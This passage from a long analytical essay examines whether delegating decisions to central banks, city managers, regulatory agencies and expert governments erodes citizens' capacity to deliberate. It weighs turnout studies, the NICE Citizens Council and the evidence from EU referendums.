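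He does not conclude that elected politicians should take everything back. Nobody can write a mandate that foresees every crisis, and a legislature that hands over interest rates has more time to examine the budget. He wants a government to be able to justify the delegation by showing that better policy makes up for its loss of control, and he wants the delegation to remain open to political argument. This seems a better account than Tucker's of what central banks do, but it relies more on citizens, who would have to know roughly what the bank decides and what the drawbacks are. In 2015, about half of the British respondents could not name the body that sets interest rates.

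Some existing arrangements already partly resemble re-chartering. The British government defines price stability for the Bank of England each year, and New Zealand's government has negotiated the target with its central bank. Both arrangements give politicians a regular occasion to reconsider the central bank's goal without setting interest rates themselves. Researchers could check fairly easily whether these occasions prompt any debate in parliament or the press. If they don't, re-chartering might become a formality too.

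### The fight over the Federal Reserve

The argument over central bank independence in the United States has intensified since 2025. The Rhodes Center Podcast's *Independent from who exactly?* (2025), an interview with Downey, recounts events up to that September. Michael Barr resigned as the Federal Reserve's head of bank supervision under pressure from Trump but stayed on its board. Trump threatened to dismiss the chair, Jerome Powell, and began to build a case around the cost of renovating the Federal Reserve's buildings. He then tried to dismiss another board member, Lisa Cook, over an allegation of mortgage fraud. Lower courts kept her in her seat while the dispute went to the Supreme Court.

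Vice President JD Vance defended the campaign in an August 2025 interview, saying "I thought the people controlled this country" and calling it anti-democratic to keep elected leaders away from monetary policy. Downey rejects this argument, although it sounds similar to her own. If the aim were democracy, she says, the administration would ask Congress to rewrite the Federal Reserve Act and debate it there. Giving one person the power to create money goes against the US Constitution, which gave that power to the legislature. She is nearly as impatient with those who rushed to defend the Federal Reserve exactly as it is, because many of them warned of bad consequences without explaining why they would happen.

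So the arguments are available, and people in public life are making them. Presidents have pressured the Federal Reserve before, but mostly in private. The public learned about Nixon's pressure on Burns from recordings. Dziuda and Pflueger quote former chair Paul Volcker recalling a meeting where an aide told him that Ronald Reagan did not want rates to go up before the election. Trump's social media posts at least make his pressure public, so citizens can debate it.

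Much of what they would learn from this fight is beside the point, however. Someone who followed the Cook case closely would learn a lot about mortgage applications and the grounds for dismissing an official, but nothing about whether slightly higher inflation is worth accepting in exchange for more jobs. Trump's complaint during his first term had more substance. As the host of The Rhodes Center Podcast recalls it, Trump said that the Federal Reserve kept wages low by raising rates whenever the economy did well. Voters can agree or disagree with that and look up what happened to wages.

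When DiGiuseppe and colleagues re-interviewed members of the public after the 2024 election, about 60% said that Trump's position on the Federal Reserve sounded at least familiar. That is a respectable share for such a dry subject, but recognising a position is much easier than answering it, and the same respondents had just moved apart along party lines. The fight is also only a weak removal test, since the Federal Reserve still sets interest rates and nobody has had to manage without it.

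Investors have given the clearest response so far. Nagel describes research by two economists at the German central bank, Ivan Frankovic and Sören Karau, who tracked markets around Trump's posts and selected press reports about the Federal Reserve. When the pressure rose, yields on government bonds fell, which suggests traders expected lower interest rates. But share prices and the dollar also fell, while gold rose, and Frankovic and Karau think investors were worried more about American institutions than about inflation. Politicians may take this reaction as a reason to stop the pressure, but it doesn't show what citizens think. Finding out whether voters can still argue about the Federal Reserve would require a survey that asks supporters of each party to state the other side's best case and then say what is wrong with it.

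## Appointed city managers in the United States

Hundreds of American cities have delegated their day-to-day government at different times, and hundreds of similar cities never have, which makes cities easier to compare than countries with independent central banks. In the early twentieth century, reformers persuaded many cities to transfer executive power from an elected mayor to a professional manager, who drew up the budget, hired the staff and ran the departments. Political scientists have long suspected that this gave residents less reason to vote, and they can use election returns to check.

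### The reform

Reformers blamed elected mayors and their party machines for corruption and waste. They first promoted the commission, a group of three to seven officials who each ran one area of city business, such as public safety, and made policy together. From the early 1910s they turned to the council-manager plan, in which voters elect a council and the council hires a manager. Dayton, Ohio, adopted the plan after a 1913 flood killed many residents. John Patterson, the city's largest employer, had led the relief effort and wanted a government of "men who are skilled in business management and social science". Nearly half of the city managers in a 1930s survey had an engineering degree, according to Grumbach, Mickey and Ziblatt's *The Insulation of Local Governance from Black Electoral Power* (2024).

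A city manager has less protection than a central banker, because the council can dismiss a manager at any time. But voters cannot, and councils often set only very broad limits on what the manager may do. The main historical study counts both the manager plan and the commission plan as reform, although the commission plan is hardly delegation, since voters usually elected the commissioners.

### Turnout before and after

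Carreri, Payson and Thompson (2023), in *When Progressives Took Power*, collected records on 455 cities between 1900 and 1940, of which 186 reformed. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in reformed cities with the change over the same years in cities that never reformed. For example, if turnout fell by eight percentage points in the reformed cities and by six in the others, the estimated effect of reform would be a two-point drop.

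This comparison is fair only if turnout in the two groups would have changed in the same way without the reform. Reformed cities were especially common in the South and Southwest, where much else was changing. So the three political scientists weighted the unreformed cities so that their average turnout matched that of the reformed cities in the years before the reform.

The turnout data covered a larger set of more than 1,300 cities. After a city reformed, turnout in its county fell by 2.0 percentage points in congressional elections and 2.2 points in presidential elections, with margins of error running from about 1 point to a little over 3. Average turnout was 49% and 55% respectively, so about one in 25 people who would otherwise have voted stayed at home. The drop appeared at the first election after the reform and grew over the next few. Without the weights, the estimated drops were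 3.4 and 3.3 points, so a good part of the raw difference came from trends already under way.

The election records give turnout only by county, so the size of the effect in cities is uncertain. If a city held half of its county's eligible voters, and turnout elsewhere in the county stayed the same, a two-point drop in the county would mean a four-point drop in the city. Many cities also shared a county with another city in the study, so their turnout figures were identical. The results were similar when the researchers kept only cities that did not share a county with another city in the study, though this left about a third of the sample.

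Reform changed city budgets much less than its supporters promised. Total spending rose by a statistically insignificant 2%, and no category of spending changed clearly. Sahn (2023), in *Reform Reconsidered*, also found no change in overall spending or revenue between 1900 and 1934, although cities that shielded their officials from elections spent more on capital projects. The gap in predicted earnings widened by 1.7% between white and Black residents and by 1.3% between business and other occupations, but did not clearly change between natives and immigrants. The Journal of Historical Political Economy has accepted the paper by Carreri and colleagues, and Thompson's website lists it with a new subtitle that mentions only "limited economic effects".

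The study includes one outcome at least related to deliberative capacity: literacy, as recorded in the census. It did not change after reform, but about 95% of residents were already literate, and someone who can read may still be unable to judge a city budget. Opinion polling barely existed before 1940, so there is probably no way to find out what residents of these cities knew about their government before and after the reform.

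### Local elections in California

In *Municipal Institutions and Voter Turnout in Local Elections*, Hajnal and Lewis (2003) studied turnout in elections for city office, where a manager should make the most difference. In late 2000 they sent a questionnaire to the clerk of every city in California and received usable turnout figures from 350. Only 44% of registered voters had voted in the latest mayoral elections and 48% in the latest council elections. The table shows how turnout differed between cities, in percentage points of registered voters, after adjusting for population, wealth, age, ethnicity and how close the election was.

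| | All elections | Held with a major state or national election | Held separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected mayor in charge, compared with a manager | +8.1 | +3.2 | +15.7 |
| Each extra service run by the city's own staff | +1.1 | +0.6 | +1.7 |
| Citizen initiative on the ballot | +4.2 | +4.1 | +4.3 |

Hajnal and Lewis conclude that people vote more when more is at stake. The first two rows fit this explanation, because a mayor's power and the city's control over services seem to matter mainly when nothing else on the ballot brings people to the polls. But managers ran 97% of the cities, so mayors ran only about ten. The 8.1-point estimate is so imprecise that the true difference could be anything from slightly below zero to about 17 points. The 15.7-point estimate is based on even fewer cities.

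Other results fit less well. If stakes drive turnout, it should also be higher where the mayor can veto decisions or write the budget, but neither power made a clear difference. Hajnal and Lewis themselves note that the result for services may have another explanation, since a city that employs its own firefighters and librarians has more employees with a personal reason to vote. The result for initiatives could reflect a heated local dispute that put the question on the ballot and also brought people out to vote.

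Election timing mattered far more than any of this. Turnout was 36 percentage points higher when a city voted on the same day as a presidential election than when it held a separate election, and timing alone explained about half of the differences in turnout between cities. The extra voters had mostly come to choose a president and voted in the city election while they were there, so it is unlikely that all of them had thought about city issues.

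So a city can greatly increase turnout without residents learning more about its affairs. A fall in turnout probably needn't reduce their knowledge either. If the people who stop voting knew little about the candidates, the average voter becomes better informed, even though residents as a whole know as much as before. Lower turnout could still leave residents less informed over time, since parties and newspapers have less reason to inform people who don't vote. Neither study measured whether residents could explain a local issue or weigh arguments about it.

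### What came with the manager

Even the fall in turnout may not have been caused by the manager, because cities usually adopted several reforms together. By 1940, 76% of the cities that Carreri and colleagues count as reformed also had non-partisan ballots, which leave out the party labels that help many voters choose. Most reformed cities also elected their councils at large, so the whole city voted on every seat and a neighbourhood could no longer choose its own councillor. Carreri and colleagues accept this and do not try to isolate the effect of the manager. They use the change of government to mark when reformers took power.

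California requires all its cities to hold non-partisan elections, so party labels cannot explain the differences there. But too few of those cities are run by mayors for a precise comparison. The historical study covers many reformed cities but cannot separate the effect of having a manager from the effects of the other reforms adopted with it.

Low turnout may also have helped bring about the reform. Grumbach and colleagues describe work by the political scientists Amy Bridges and Richard Kronick, who found that cities with lower turnout in 1908 were much more likely to have a manager by 1934. Reformers often first made it harder for working-class people to vote, then won the referendum on the new city charter among the remaining voters. Carreri and colleagues' weights should remove differences in turnout that existed before the reform, but they cannot remove the effect of voting restrictions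 introduced with it or soon afterwards.

Some cities adopted managers at least partly to limit the power of Black voters. Between 1940 and 1970, more than three million Black Americans left the South, mostly for cities where they could vote. Grumbach and colleagues tested whether cities that received more of these migrants were more likely to switch to a manager. Migrants often chose cities with plenty of public jobs, and these tended to have party machines strong enough to block reform, which would bias a simple comparison. The researchers therefore used only the part of the migration predicted by economic conditions in the places people left and by where earlier migrants had settled.

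They estimate that moving from the migration level of the area around Lancaster and Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, to that of the Philadelphia area raised the probability of a switch by 10 to 34 percentage points. The estimate depends on which other differences between places they adjust for, and the lower figure is not statistically significant by the usual standard. Over the same period, the share of cities in their sample with a manager rose from 15% to 42%. Most of these adoptions came after the ones Carreri and colleagues studied, so they don't explain the earlier fall in turnout. The earlier reformers were more worried about immigrants and the working class.

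In Santa Monica, California, the Chamber of Commerce and the main newspaper campaigned in 1946 to replace an elected commission with a manager and a council elected at large. The newspaper rejected the idea that minorities needed representation and wrote that the city should become "a remarkably homogeneous community". Opponents replied that a manager answering to such a council would control the police chief, the city attorney and the health officer, and asked where working people and minorities would then go for help. A proposal to ban discrimination in employment was on the same ballot. About 85% of people who opposed that proposal voted for the new charter, and more than two thirds of those who supported it voted against. (These shares are estimates from precinct results, since nobody can see individual ballots.)

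The opponents had thought carefully about what delegation would do. At a meeting in Atlantic City in 1940, a Black speaker offered his ward's support for a manager if the city would desegregate its public accommodations, and got no answer. Another asked the plan's main advocate how much authority the manager would have, and she told Black residents to "forget self and race". If such residents later stopped voting because their votes had less effect, they lost influence, but the fall in turnout would not show that they had become worse at thinking about politics.

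The two forms of government have become more alike since the 1980s. Many cities with mayors have hired professional administrators, and many cities with managers have given their mayors more power. Grumbach and colleagues cite a 2014 study that found both types of city now respond about equally to public opinion. A modern comparison such as the one in California may therefore understate the effect of the original reform.

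### Why fewer people voted for president

Carreri and colleagues find that turnout in national elections fell after cities switched to appointed managers. They have no figures for city elections. City managers have no say over tariffs or wars, so a vote for president mattered as much after the switch as before. If people responded only to what their vote could change, turnout should have fallen in city elections but not in national ones. The fall in national turnout therefore needs another explanation.

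One possibility is that parties became worse at getting people to the polls. Party machines gave city jobs to loyal supporters, who went door to door at election time and could bring out votes for Congress as well as for the mayor. A manager who hired on merit took this reward away. However, the share of residents with local government jobs did not change after reform, nor did the gap between natives and immigrants in holding them. This evidence weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the parties may still have lost control over who got the jobs.

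Registration rules are at least as plausible an explanation. Carreri and colleagues point out that reformers, once in power, tended to impose stricter registration and literacy requirements. People who could not meet them lost the vote for president as well as for city council, however interested or capable they were.

Habit, weakening party organisations and registration rules could each explain why the drop in turnout grew. A person who skips one election may be more likely to skip the next, and young people who grow up among non-voters may never start. Party organisations can also decline slowly, and registration rules keep hindering people who move house or come of age. To separate these explanations, researchers could compare reformed cities that tightened their registration rules with those that did not.

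Charter schools, which are publicly funded but run by private organisations outside the elected school board's control, show more clearly what happens when only the local stakes fall. *Government Privatization and Political Participation* (Cook, Kogan and colleagues, 2019) found that fewer people voted in Ohio school board elections as more children moved to charter schools, but found little evidence that turnout changed in other elections. The effect was concentrated in districts with many poor, minority and low-achieving students. According to Education Week (2019), each one-percentage-point rise in the share of children at charter schools reduced votes in school board elections by about 2.5% to 4%.

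This decline is larger than individual parents' incentives can easily explain. If 1% of children leave and all their parents stop voting, votes should fall by about 1% at most, unless those parents had voted far more often than everyone else. Other people must have stopped voting too, perhaps because candidates and local groups campaigned less. Still, the decline stayed within school board politics, while the effects of the city reforms reached national elections. Changes to parties and voting rules are therefore a more likely explanation for the cities than residents losing interest because a manager ran the city.

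### When a state takes over

American states sometimes impose a much harsher form of delegation, in which the governor appoints an emergency manager to run a city in financial trouble. A brief on The Society Pages, a sociology website, lists powers that may include approving budgets, dismissing staff, cancelling collective bargaining agreements and dissolving the city's charter. Local elected officials lose most or all of their authority. If taking decisions away from voters quickly makes them give up on politics, the effect should be visible in these cities.

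Michigan has used these powers more than most states. The news organisation ProPublica counts ten municipalities there that have had an emergency manager since 2000. Seamster's *When Democracy Disappears* (2018), a case study of Benton Harbor, found that the policy had taken local self-government from half of Michigan's Black residents and only 2% of its white residents. Residents' race and economic status and the city's reliance on state funds predicted takeovers better than financial distress did, according to research that the University of Michigan summarises. Comparing these cities with others that were equally short of money would therefore not be enough to show how takeovers affect political participation.

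No such study seems to exist. *Decree or democracy?*, which measured only finances, compared eight takeovers with similar distressed governments and found healthier budgets in the short run but no significant overall improvement in the long run. Education Week's *State Takeovers of School Districts Still Happen. New Research Questions Their Value* (2024) describes studies of school budgets and academic results, which mostly found little benefit. Chalkbeat's *Struggling schools don’t get a boost from state takeovers, study shows* reports that takeovers often changed little about how schools were run. This research does not show whether parents still followed school issues after their elected board lost power.

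In November 2012, 82% of Detroit voters opposed Michigan's emergency manager law in a referendum, as The Nation's *Austerity's Cruelest Cut* reported. The law lost statewide, but the legislature passed a replacement the following month, and in 2013 the state put Kevyn Orr in charge of the city. Detroit elected a mayor that November, though the office had very little power. Turnout was just over 25%, according to Michigan Public's *Voter turnout tops expectations in Detroit* (2013). That was about the same as in 2009, when the mayor still ran the city, but well below earlier mayoral elections.

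That figure shows no sudden collapse in participation. But it covers only one election, held after a few months of emergency management, and many voters probably expected the new mayor to regain the usual powers soon. Turnout had also fallen before Orr arrived, so the takeover cannot have caused that earlier decline.

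## Regulatory agencies and governments of experts

City managers mostly carry out policy, but regulatory agencies also write it, in rules that bind people much as statutes do. They decide how much pollution a factory may emit, which medicines a health service will pay for and which terms employers may put in a contract. They look better for citizens than managers do in one respect, because the law often obliges them to publish their evidence and reasons, and sometimes to invite comments from anyone. Citizens could learn a good deal from this if they used it.

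### How an American agency makes a rule

In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out the usual rulemaking process, called notice and comment. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, followed the full process when it tried to ban non-compete clauses, contract terms that stop employees from leaving to work for a rival.

An agency needs a statute that authorises it to make a rule. When the Federal Trade Commission proposed banning noncompete clauses in January 2023, it relied on a statute from 1914. An agency must also publish a notice that explains the proposed rule and its legal basis, and courts generally expect it to disclose the studies behind the proposal. In its notice, the Commission reviewed research on wages and estimated that a ban would raise workers' earnings by nearly $300 billion a year. The public then has time to comment, often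 30 to 60 days. The Commission allowed about 90 days and received more than 26,000 comments, over 25,000 of them in favour of a ban.

The agency must consider the comments, answer the significant ones and publish its reasons with the final rule. The Commission adopted its ban in April 2024 by three votes to two, after changing it so that employers could keep existing clauses for senior executives. Opponents can then go to court. A federal judge in Texas struck the ban down that August, partly because she did not think the 1914 statute gave the Commission this power, and in 2025 the Commission dropped its appeal. (Agencies can skip the comment stage if they have good cause, such as an emergency.)

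So thousands of people could explain how a rule would affect them and challenge the published file. But they wrote to the Commission rather than to one another, and none of them had to read or answer submissions from the other side, so commenting gives people little practice in weighing opposing views.

### Who comments and who gets changes

Few agency rules attract wide interest from ordinary people. In *Delegation and Time* (2020), the law professors Adler and Walker call economic interests the "dominant participants" in agency proceedings. They cite a study by Wendy Wagner and colleagues of the Environmental Protection Agency's rules on toxic air pollution, which found that industry sent about 80% of the comments and public interest groups about 4%. Industry had also been in touch with the agency far more often than those groups before the agency published its proposals, when changes are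 easiest to make.

Business comments also seem to have more effect. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001. Agencies tended to change their final rules in the direction that business commenters wanted, but not in the direction that other commenters wanted. This may be partly because a manufacturer can tell an agency that a filter fails in cold weather, which is more useful for drafting a rule than a resident's wish for cleaner air. People who argue with agencies as part of their job also get the most practice at it.

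Large numbers of comments are not good evidence of public engagement either. When the Federal Communications Commission proposed in 2017 to repeal its rules on equal treatment of internet traffic, it received about 22 million comments. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced about 8.5 million of these, and one college student produced another 7.7 million.

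### Lay members inside an expert body

Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) went further and paid for ordinary people to deliberate. NICE has advised the National Health Service since 1999 on which treatments to fund. It compares treatments by their cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), the equivalent of one year in full health. A drug that costs £60,000 more than the current treatment and gives a patient two extra QALYs costs £30,000 per QALY. From 2004, NICE normally considered a treatment good value if it cost less than £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY, because paying more would take money from patients who could gain more from it.

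This arithmetic can't settle whether a year of life for a child should count for more than a year for a pensioner. NICE accepted that its committees had "no particular legitimacy" to determine society's values (Charlton, 2019, *NICE and Fair?*), and in 2002 it set up a Citizens Council of 30 members meant to reflect the British public. The BMJ reported that doctors, nurses and representatives of patient groups could not join. The head of the Patients Association predicted that many would see the council as a "toothless tiger".

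NICE set the questions, and the council heard from experts, discussed each question over two or three days and reported to NICE's board. NICE lists questions on whether to pay people to adopt healthier habits (2010), how to value future costs and benefits (2011) and how to trade fairness against efficiency (2014). NICE had earlier asked about age, and 22 members felt strongly that it should not favour age groups because of the social roles they tend to fill, according to Culyer (2009), who found the wording of their answer somewhat ambiguous.

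Members could also criticise the methods of NICE's experts. In one report, the NICE Citizens Council asked for a "thoughtful and penetrating review" of the QALY and of the questionnaire used to measure quality of life. Members did not want to abandon either, but thought that NICE should perhaps give more weight to people who had lived with the conditions. The objection is reasonable, and health economists debate it too.

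Davies, Wetherell and Barnett (2006), in *Citizens at the centre*, observed the first four meetings and analysed 64 hours of recordings to find out how far members weighed arguments together rather than listening to speakers or stating opinions in turn. They concluded that deliberation was fragile and intermittent, and needed a lot of careful support. After the first meeting, NICE changed the mix of sessions and the way facilitators ran them. The chapter *Better by design?* reports encouraging results from measures taken at the second and third meetings, and *Reactions, reflections and reworkings* describes a "perceptible rise" in deliberation, though important problems remained.

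The improvement suggests that how well people deliberate depends partly on how meetings are run. But members had also had more practice by then, and the study had no comparison group to separate the two effects. It also measured only discussion in the room, so it can't show whether members reasoned better about other public questions afterwards. A questionnaire tracked members' views at a later meeting, according to the NICE Citizens Council's *Quality Adjusted Life Years (QALYs) and the severity of illness* (2008), but a change of opinion doesn't show a gain in skill. *The Dutch Citizen Forum on Public Reimbursement of Healthcare* found that participants in a similar exercise in the Netherlands came to appreciate the need for hard choices and became more willing to consider cost.

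Before the fourth meeting, NICE drew lots to replace ten of its members because it hoped to keep members' common sense from being diluted as they learned about health policy. Replacing members does spread the experience to more people. But NICE treated their learning as a drawback, whereas Tocqueville valued the jury because it educated the jurors.

The council influenced policy for a while. In 2005, NICE issued 13 principles on social values that drew on the council's work. Appraisal committees used them as guidance but could depart from them for good reasons. Charlton found that more rigid rules later replaced them. In 2008, NICE rejected several drugs for late-stage cancer. After a public outcry, it introduced a rule that in effect raised the limit to £50,000 per QALY for some treatments that extend the lives of dying patients. The patients who stood to gain were easy to identify and could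 protest, unlike those who would lose other care as a result. A lay council can consider both groups, but this one last met in 2015.

NICE now runs NICE Listens, which recruits new people for each topic and hires contractors to lead the discussions. Its four dialogues between 2021 and 2025 each involved 23 to 56 people, 130 in total, or about one in 350,000 adults in England. The latest was about how much extra weight to give to severe illness, after NICE had already introduced such a weighting. None covered how much the health service should pay for a QALY. In December 2025, the government agreed to raise the usual range to £25,000 to £35,000 as part of a drug-pricing deal with the United States.

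### Parties and voters withdraw

The political scientist Peter Mair made the broadest case for erosion in his posthumous book *Ruling the Void* (2013). He described two withdrawals that reinforce each other. Citizens became less likely to vote, join a party or stay loyal to one. Party leaders moved closer to the state, where public money and official posts made them less dependent on members. Leaders with a weak following found it convenient to leave difficult decisions to agencies, central banks and the European Union (EU). Voters then had less reason to pay attention to parties because the parties decided less.

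For Mair, the EU was the clearest case. Voters can replace their national government, but they cannot vote out the people responsible for EU policy. Someone who dislikes a policy therefore has no obvious way to oppose it except to oppose the EU itself. If Mair was right, people lose the distinction between a bad decision and a bad institution, which would weaken their capacity to deliberate.

Mair's figures support a weaker claim than this, because they measure participation, and a person can leave a party and still follow politics closely. Average turnout in western Europe stayed above 80% from the 1950s to the 1980s and fell below 78% in the 1990s, and party membership in the older democracies fell by nearly half between 1980 and the late 2000s. The timing also fits the argument poorly, because party membership in Britain and Denmark was falling decades before the main transfers of power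 to the EU and to independent central banks.

Meyerrose's *Eroding Democracy from the Outside In* tests a related argument on 81 countries that were democracies when the Cold War ended. She scored international organisations on how far they can bind their members, how independently they act and how many policy areas they cover. Countries that belonged to more of the powerful organisations were more likely to see elected leaders weaken democratic institutions. They also tended to have stronger executives and weaker representative bodies, such as parties and legislatures. This supports what Mair says about parties, but Meyerrose did not measure what citizens knew or how they reasoned. Countries also choose which organisations to join, so the difference may have other causes.

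### Old laws and idle legislatures

Adler and Walker think that the age of a delegation matters as well as its breadth. When the Federal Communications Commission first wrote rules for equal treatment of internet traffic, in 2010, it relied on a 1934 statute that Congress had last revised substantially in 1996. When the Environmental Protection Agency began to limit greenhouse gases, it relied on a clean air law that Congress had not written with them in mind and had last changed significantly in 1990. An agency can thus make policy that Congress never considered when it passed the law and would not pass now. Pierce (2020) extends the complaint to old laws that give broad powers to presidents, such as a 1962 trade act that Donald Trump used, which suggests that legislatures can get out of practice even when no experts are involved.

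The two professors argue that delegation makes Congress less likely to revisit a subject. In a crisis, legislators can pass a broad law, appear to have acted and let an agency take the blame if things go wrong. Until 2024, under a doctrine known as Chevron deference, courts also accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, so Congress had less need to clarify what it meant. The professors propose that Congress go back to regularly renewing the laws that give agencies their powers, with expiry dates in some cases to force it to act. They expect committee members and their staff to learn more about the subject in the process. Downey's plan to re-charter the Federal Reserve is similar.

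Simon Haeder and Susan Webb Yackee object that the article largely assumes old delegations are a problem (*How Long is Too Long for Legislative Delegation?*, The Regulatory Review). They matched almost 350 laws that gave the Interior Department new powers with the rules that followed. The typical wait for a draft rule was just over a year when Congress gave a narrow instruction, but many years when it delegated broadly. So Congress can shorten the wait by writing more specific laws. Their data do not show whether legislators who delegate broadly become worse at legislating.

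Congress has also weakened itself by cutting the number and pay of its committee staff and by closing its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on scientific questions. Legislators without advisers would struggle with a clean air bill even if no agency existed, although Congress may find it easier to cut advisers when an agency does the work.

Renewal dates seem to help when legislators respect them. Officials at the Department of Agriculture said in interviews that renewing the farm bill every five or six years had greatly strengthened their relationship with the responsible committees. But in 2019, nearly 1,000 authorisations for federal spending had expired, and Congress routinely funds such programmes anyway. Even the 2018 farm bill was not renewed when it came due in 2023, and Congress extended it more than once instead. The end of Chevron deference offers a cleaner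 test of Adler and Walker's argument. If the doctrine discouraged Congress from revisiting old laws, Congress should now amend them more often, and researchers can check this by counting the amendments.

### Cabinets without politicians

Sometimes parties hand the whole government to experts. In November 2011, with Italy struggling to borrow at affordable rates, President Giorgio Napolitano asked the economist Mario Monti to form a cabinet. Monti appointed no party politicians, but the main parties supported him in parliament while he raised the pension age and brought back a property tax on main homes. He was delegated much broader powers than an independent central bank, although parliament could dismiss him at any time.

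Turnout is the easiest thing to check. The table uses official figures to show how turnout changed, in percentage points, from one lower-house election to the next, and who was prime minister at each vote. An asterisk marks governments led by experts from outside parliament.

| Election | Prime minister | Change in turnout |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Carlo Azeglio Ciampi* | −1.0 |
| 1996 | Lamberto Dini* | −3.4 |
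| 2001 | Giuliano Amato | −1.5 |
| 2006 | Silvio Berlusconi | +2.2 |
| 2008 | Romano Prodi | −3.1 |
| 2013 | Mario Monti* | −5.3 |
| 2018 | Paolo Gentiloni | −2.3 |
| 2022 | Mario Draghi* | −9.0 |

Turnout fell by an average of 4.7 points when an expert was in charge and 1.2 points otherwise. This is weak evidence against governments of experts, because there are only eight elections and Ciampi and Draghi had many party politicians in their cabinets. Italy also turned to experts when its parties were already in trouble. In a thesis on more than 25 such governments, Pastorella regards them as symptoms of the decline of party democracy and finds that, among other things, scandals made them more likely. A scandal or a recession can put people off voting whoever governs. In Spain, which had a similar debt crisis but kept a party government, turnout fell by 4.9 points between 2008 and 2011, almost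 as much as in Italy under Monti.

Italians also kept reacting to politics. In 2013 about a quarter of voters chose the Five Star Movement, a new party that attacked the whole political class, while Monti's own alliance won only about a tenth of the vote. This is evidence that people judged the government, but it doesn't show whether they judged it well. To test that, researchers would need to have asked the same people about pensions or public debt before and after Monti's 17 months in office. Turnout figures can't show how well people understood these issues.

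### Did citizens want to be spared?

Public disengagement may lead to delegation, rather than the reverse. In *Stealth Democracy* (2002), the political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse argued that many Americans dislike political argument and would willingly leave decisions to others if they trusted those people not to be self-serving. In their survey, 86% agreed that elected officials would help more if they stopped talking and took action, and 60% thought compromise meant selling out one's principles. About 31% thought government would run better if independent, unelected experts made the decisions.

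If most people feel this way, politicians who delegate are giving voters what they want, and we can infer little about an agency's effects from low interest in its work. Voters' ignorance might even protect agencies. In Pond's (2021) model in *Biased politicians and independent agencies*, voters can't tell a good reform of an agency from a self-serving one. Where politicians are often biased, voters therefore punish any reform, and politicians leave the agency alone. A researcher who found ignorant voters and independent agencies in the same places could easily conclude that independence had caused the ignorance.

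But people who dislike politics as it is may still want to deliberate. Michael Neblo and colleagues tested this in *Who Wants to Deliberate—And Why?* (2010) by asking Americans whether they would like to take part in a discussion, and inviting some of them to a real online session with their own member of Congress. Willingness was much higher than Hibbing and Theiss-Morse's account would suggest, and highest among people whom ordinary politics tends to put off, including younger people, people on lower incomes and members of racial minorities.

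A related experiment by three of the same researchers came closer to measuring capacity. They randomly offered some constituents an online session about immigration with their representative, and gave others only reading material or nothing. People offered the session learned more about immigration policy, including those who had known little about politics, mainly because they paid more attention to the subject outside the session. The chance to discuss it with their representative was apparently enough to motivate them, though they could hardly have expected to change federal law.

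These results make it hard to believe that citizens simply want experts to handle politics for them, although a chance to talk to a member of Congress is unusual, and people might tire of monthly invitations to discuss food labelling. Survey respondents who say politicians should stop talking and act may be complaining about the quality of the talk. If so, delegation could deepen disengagement that it did not cause, because it removes poor opportunities for debate without providing better ones.

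### When delegation provokes a backlash

Voters sometimes take power back from experts. In an article for ProMarket, Gabriele Gratton and Jacob Edenhofer describe their model of why this happens. They generously assume that experts choose whatever produces the greatest total benefit for society. Suppose 60 of 100 voters get a benefit of 11 from policy A and 10 from policy B, while the other 40 get nothing from A and 10 from B. A majority would vote for A, which has a total benefit of 660, while experts would choose B, which has a total of 1,000.

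The 60 voters lose a little under the experts, but they may accept this loss as insurance. If they expect to be outvoted next time and get nothing, a certain 10 could be better than a chance of 11. If only the next election matters, they should delegate unless they are at least 91% sure of staying in the majority, because 91% of 11 is about 10.

Now suppose the experts' policy always suits one group better, giving it 10 and the other group only 5. The favoured group still delegates unless its chance of staying in power is at least 91%. But the other group will take back control when it wins if its chance of staying in power is above about 45%. Between those two figures, the country alternates between delegating under the favoured group and reversing it under the other. If the majority changes often enough, or if experts favour different groups at different times, both groups may prefer to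 leave the experts in place.

Voters in this model turn against experts because the experts' policy is worse for them, even though it is better for society as a whole. None of them is ignorant or has lost the ability to reason, so a populist revolt against an agency is not enough to show that delegation has eroded anyone's judgment. The model leaves out what Mair thought most important, which is how people's interest in politics changes when parties stop arguing about a subject.

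The evidence for the cycle is the mathematics and some case studies. UNSW BusinessThink's *The democracy seesaw* describes the cases of central banks, Britain's climate advisers and Germany's debt brake, a constitutional rule that limits federal borrowing to 0.35% of national income. The Social Democrats and Christian Democrats introduced the debt brake together in 2009. In 2023 Germany's constitutional court interpreted it strictly, which wrecked the budget of a government led by the Social Democrats, who then pressed for reform. This fits the model, since the side that kept losing from the rule wanted to change it. But when parliament loosened the debt brake in March 2025, the Christian Democrats also voted for the change, though they had defended the rule in the election campaign a few weeks earlier. Fear of Russia and doubts about American protection seem to explain their change of mind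 better than any calculation about future majorities.

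## Referendums and jury service

If people lose competence when experts take decisions away from them, they should gain some when a decision is handed to them. Referendums and juries both offer a way to test this. A referendum puts a question to every voter, while a jury has a dozen people or fewer discuss a case and settle it. Finding a gain wouldn't prove that delegation causes a loss, because people might learn from a new responsibility without forgetting much when they lose an old one. But if making decisions taught people nothing, it would be hard to see why they should lose competence when they stop.

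### Europeans who voted on Europe

Between 1992 and 1994, some European countries held referendums on the Maastricht Treaty, which created the European Union, or on whether to join it. Others left these questions to their parliaments. In *Are Voters Better Informed When They Have a Larger Say in Politics?*, Benz and Stutzer (2002) used a 1996 survey to test whether citizens of the referendum countries knew more about the EU. Interviewers asked roughly 65,000 people in 15 countries ten factual questions, such as how many members the EU had, who led the European Commission and when euro notes and coins would arrive.

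People in the six countries that had held a referendum answered 3.82 questions correctly on average, compared with 3.21 elsewhere, a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The evidence weakened after Benz and Stutzer adjusted for education, income, age and other differences, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight. The gap was statistically significant once they also accounted for Belgium and Luxembourg, where many people live close to EU institutions.

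The knowledge gap came from Denmark, which last voted in 1993, and from Austria, Finland and Sweden, which voted in 1994. People in France and Ireland, which voted in 1992, knew no more than people in countries without a referendum. Benz and Stutzer conclude that the knowledge fades when referendums are rare. They may be right, but Austria, Finland and Sweden had also just joined the EU, and their newspapers would have covered it heavily even if parliament had made the decision. Denmark had been a member for two decades, so its high score is better evidence of a referendum's effect, though it is only one country.

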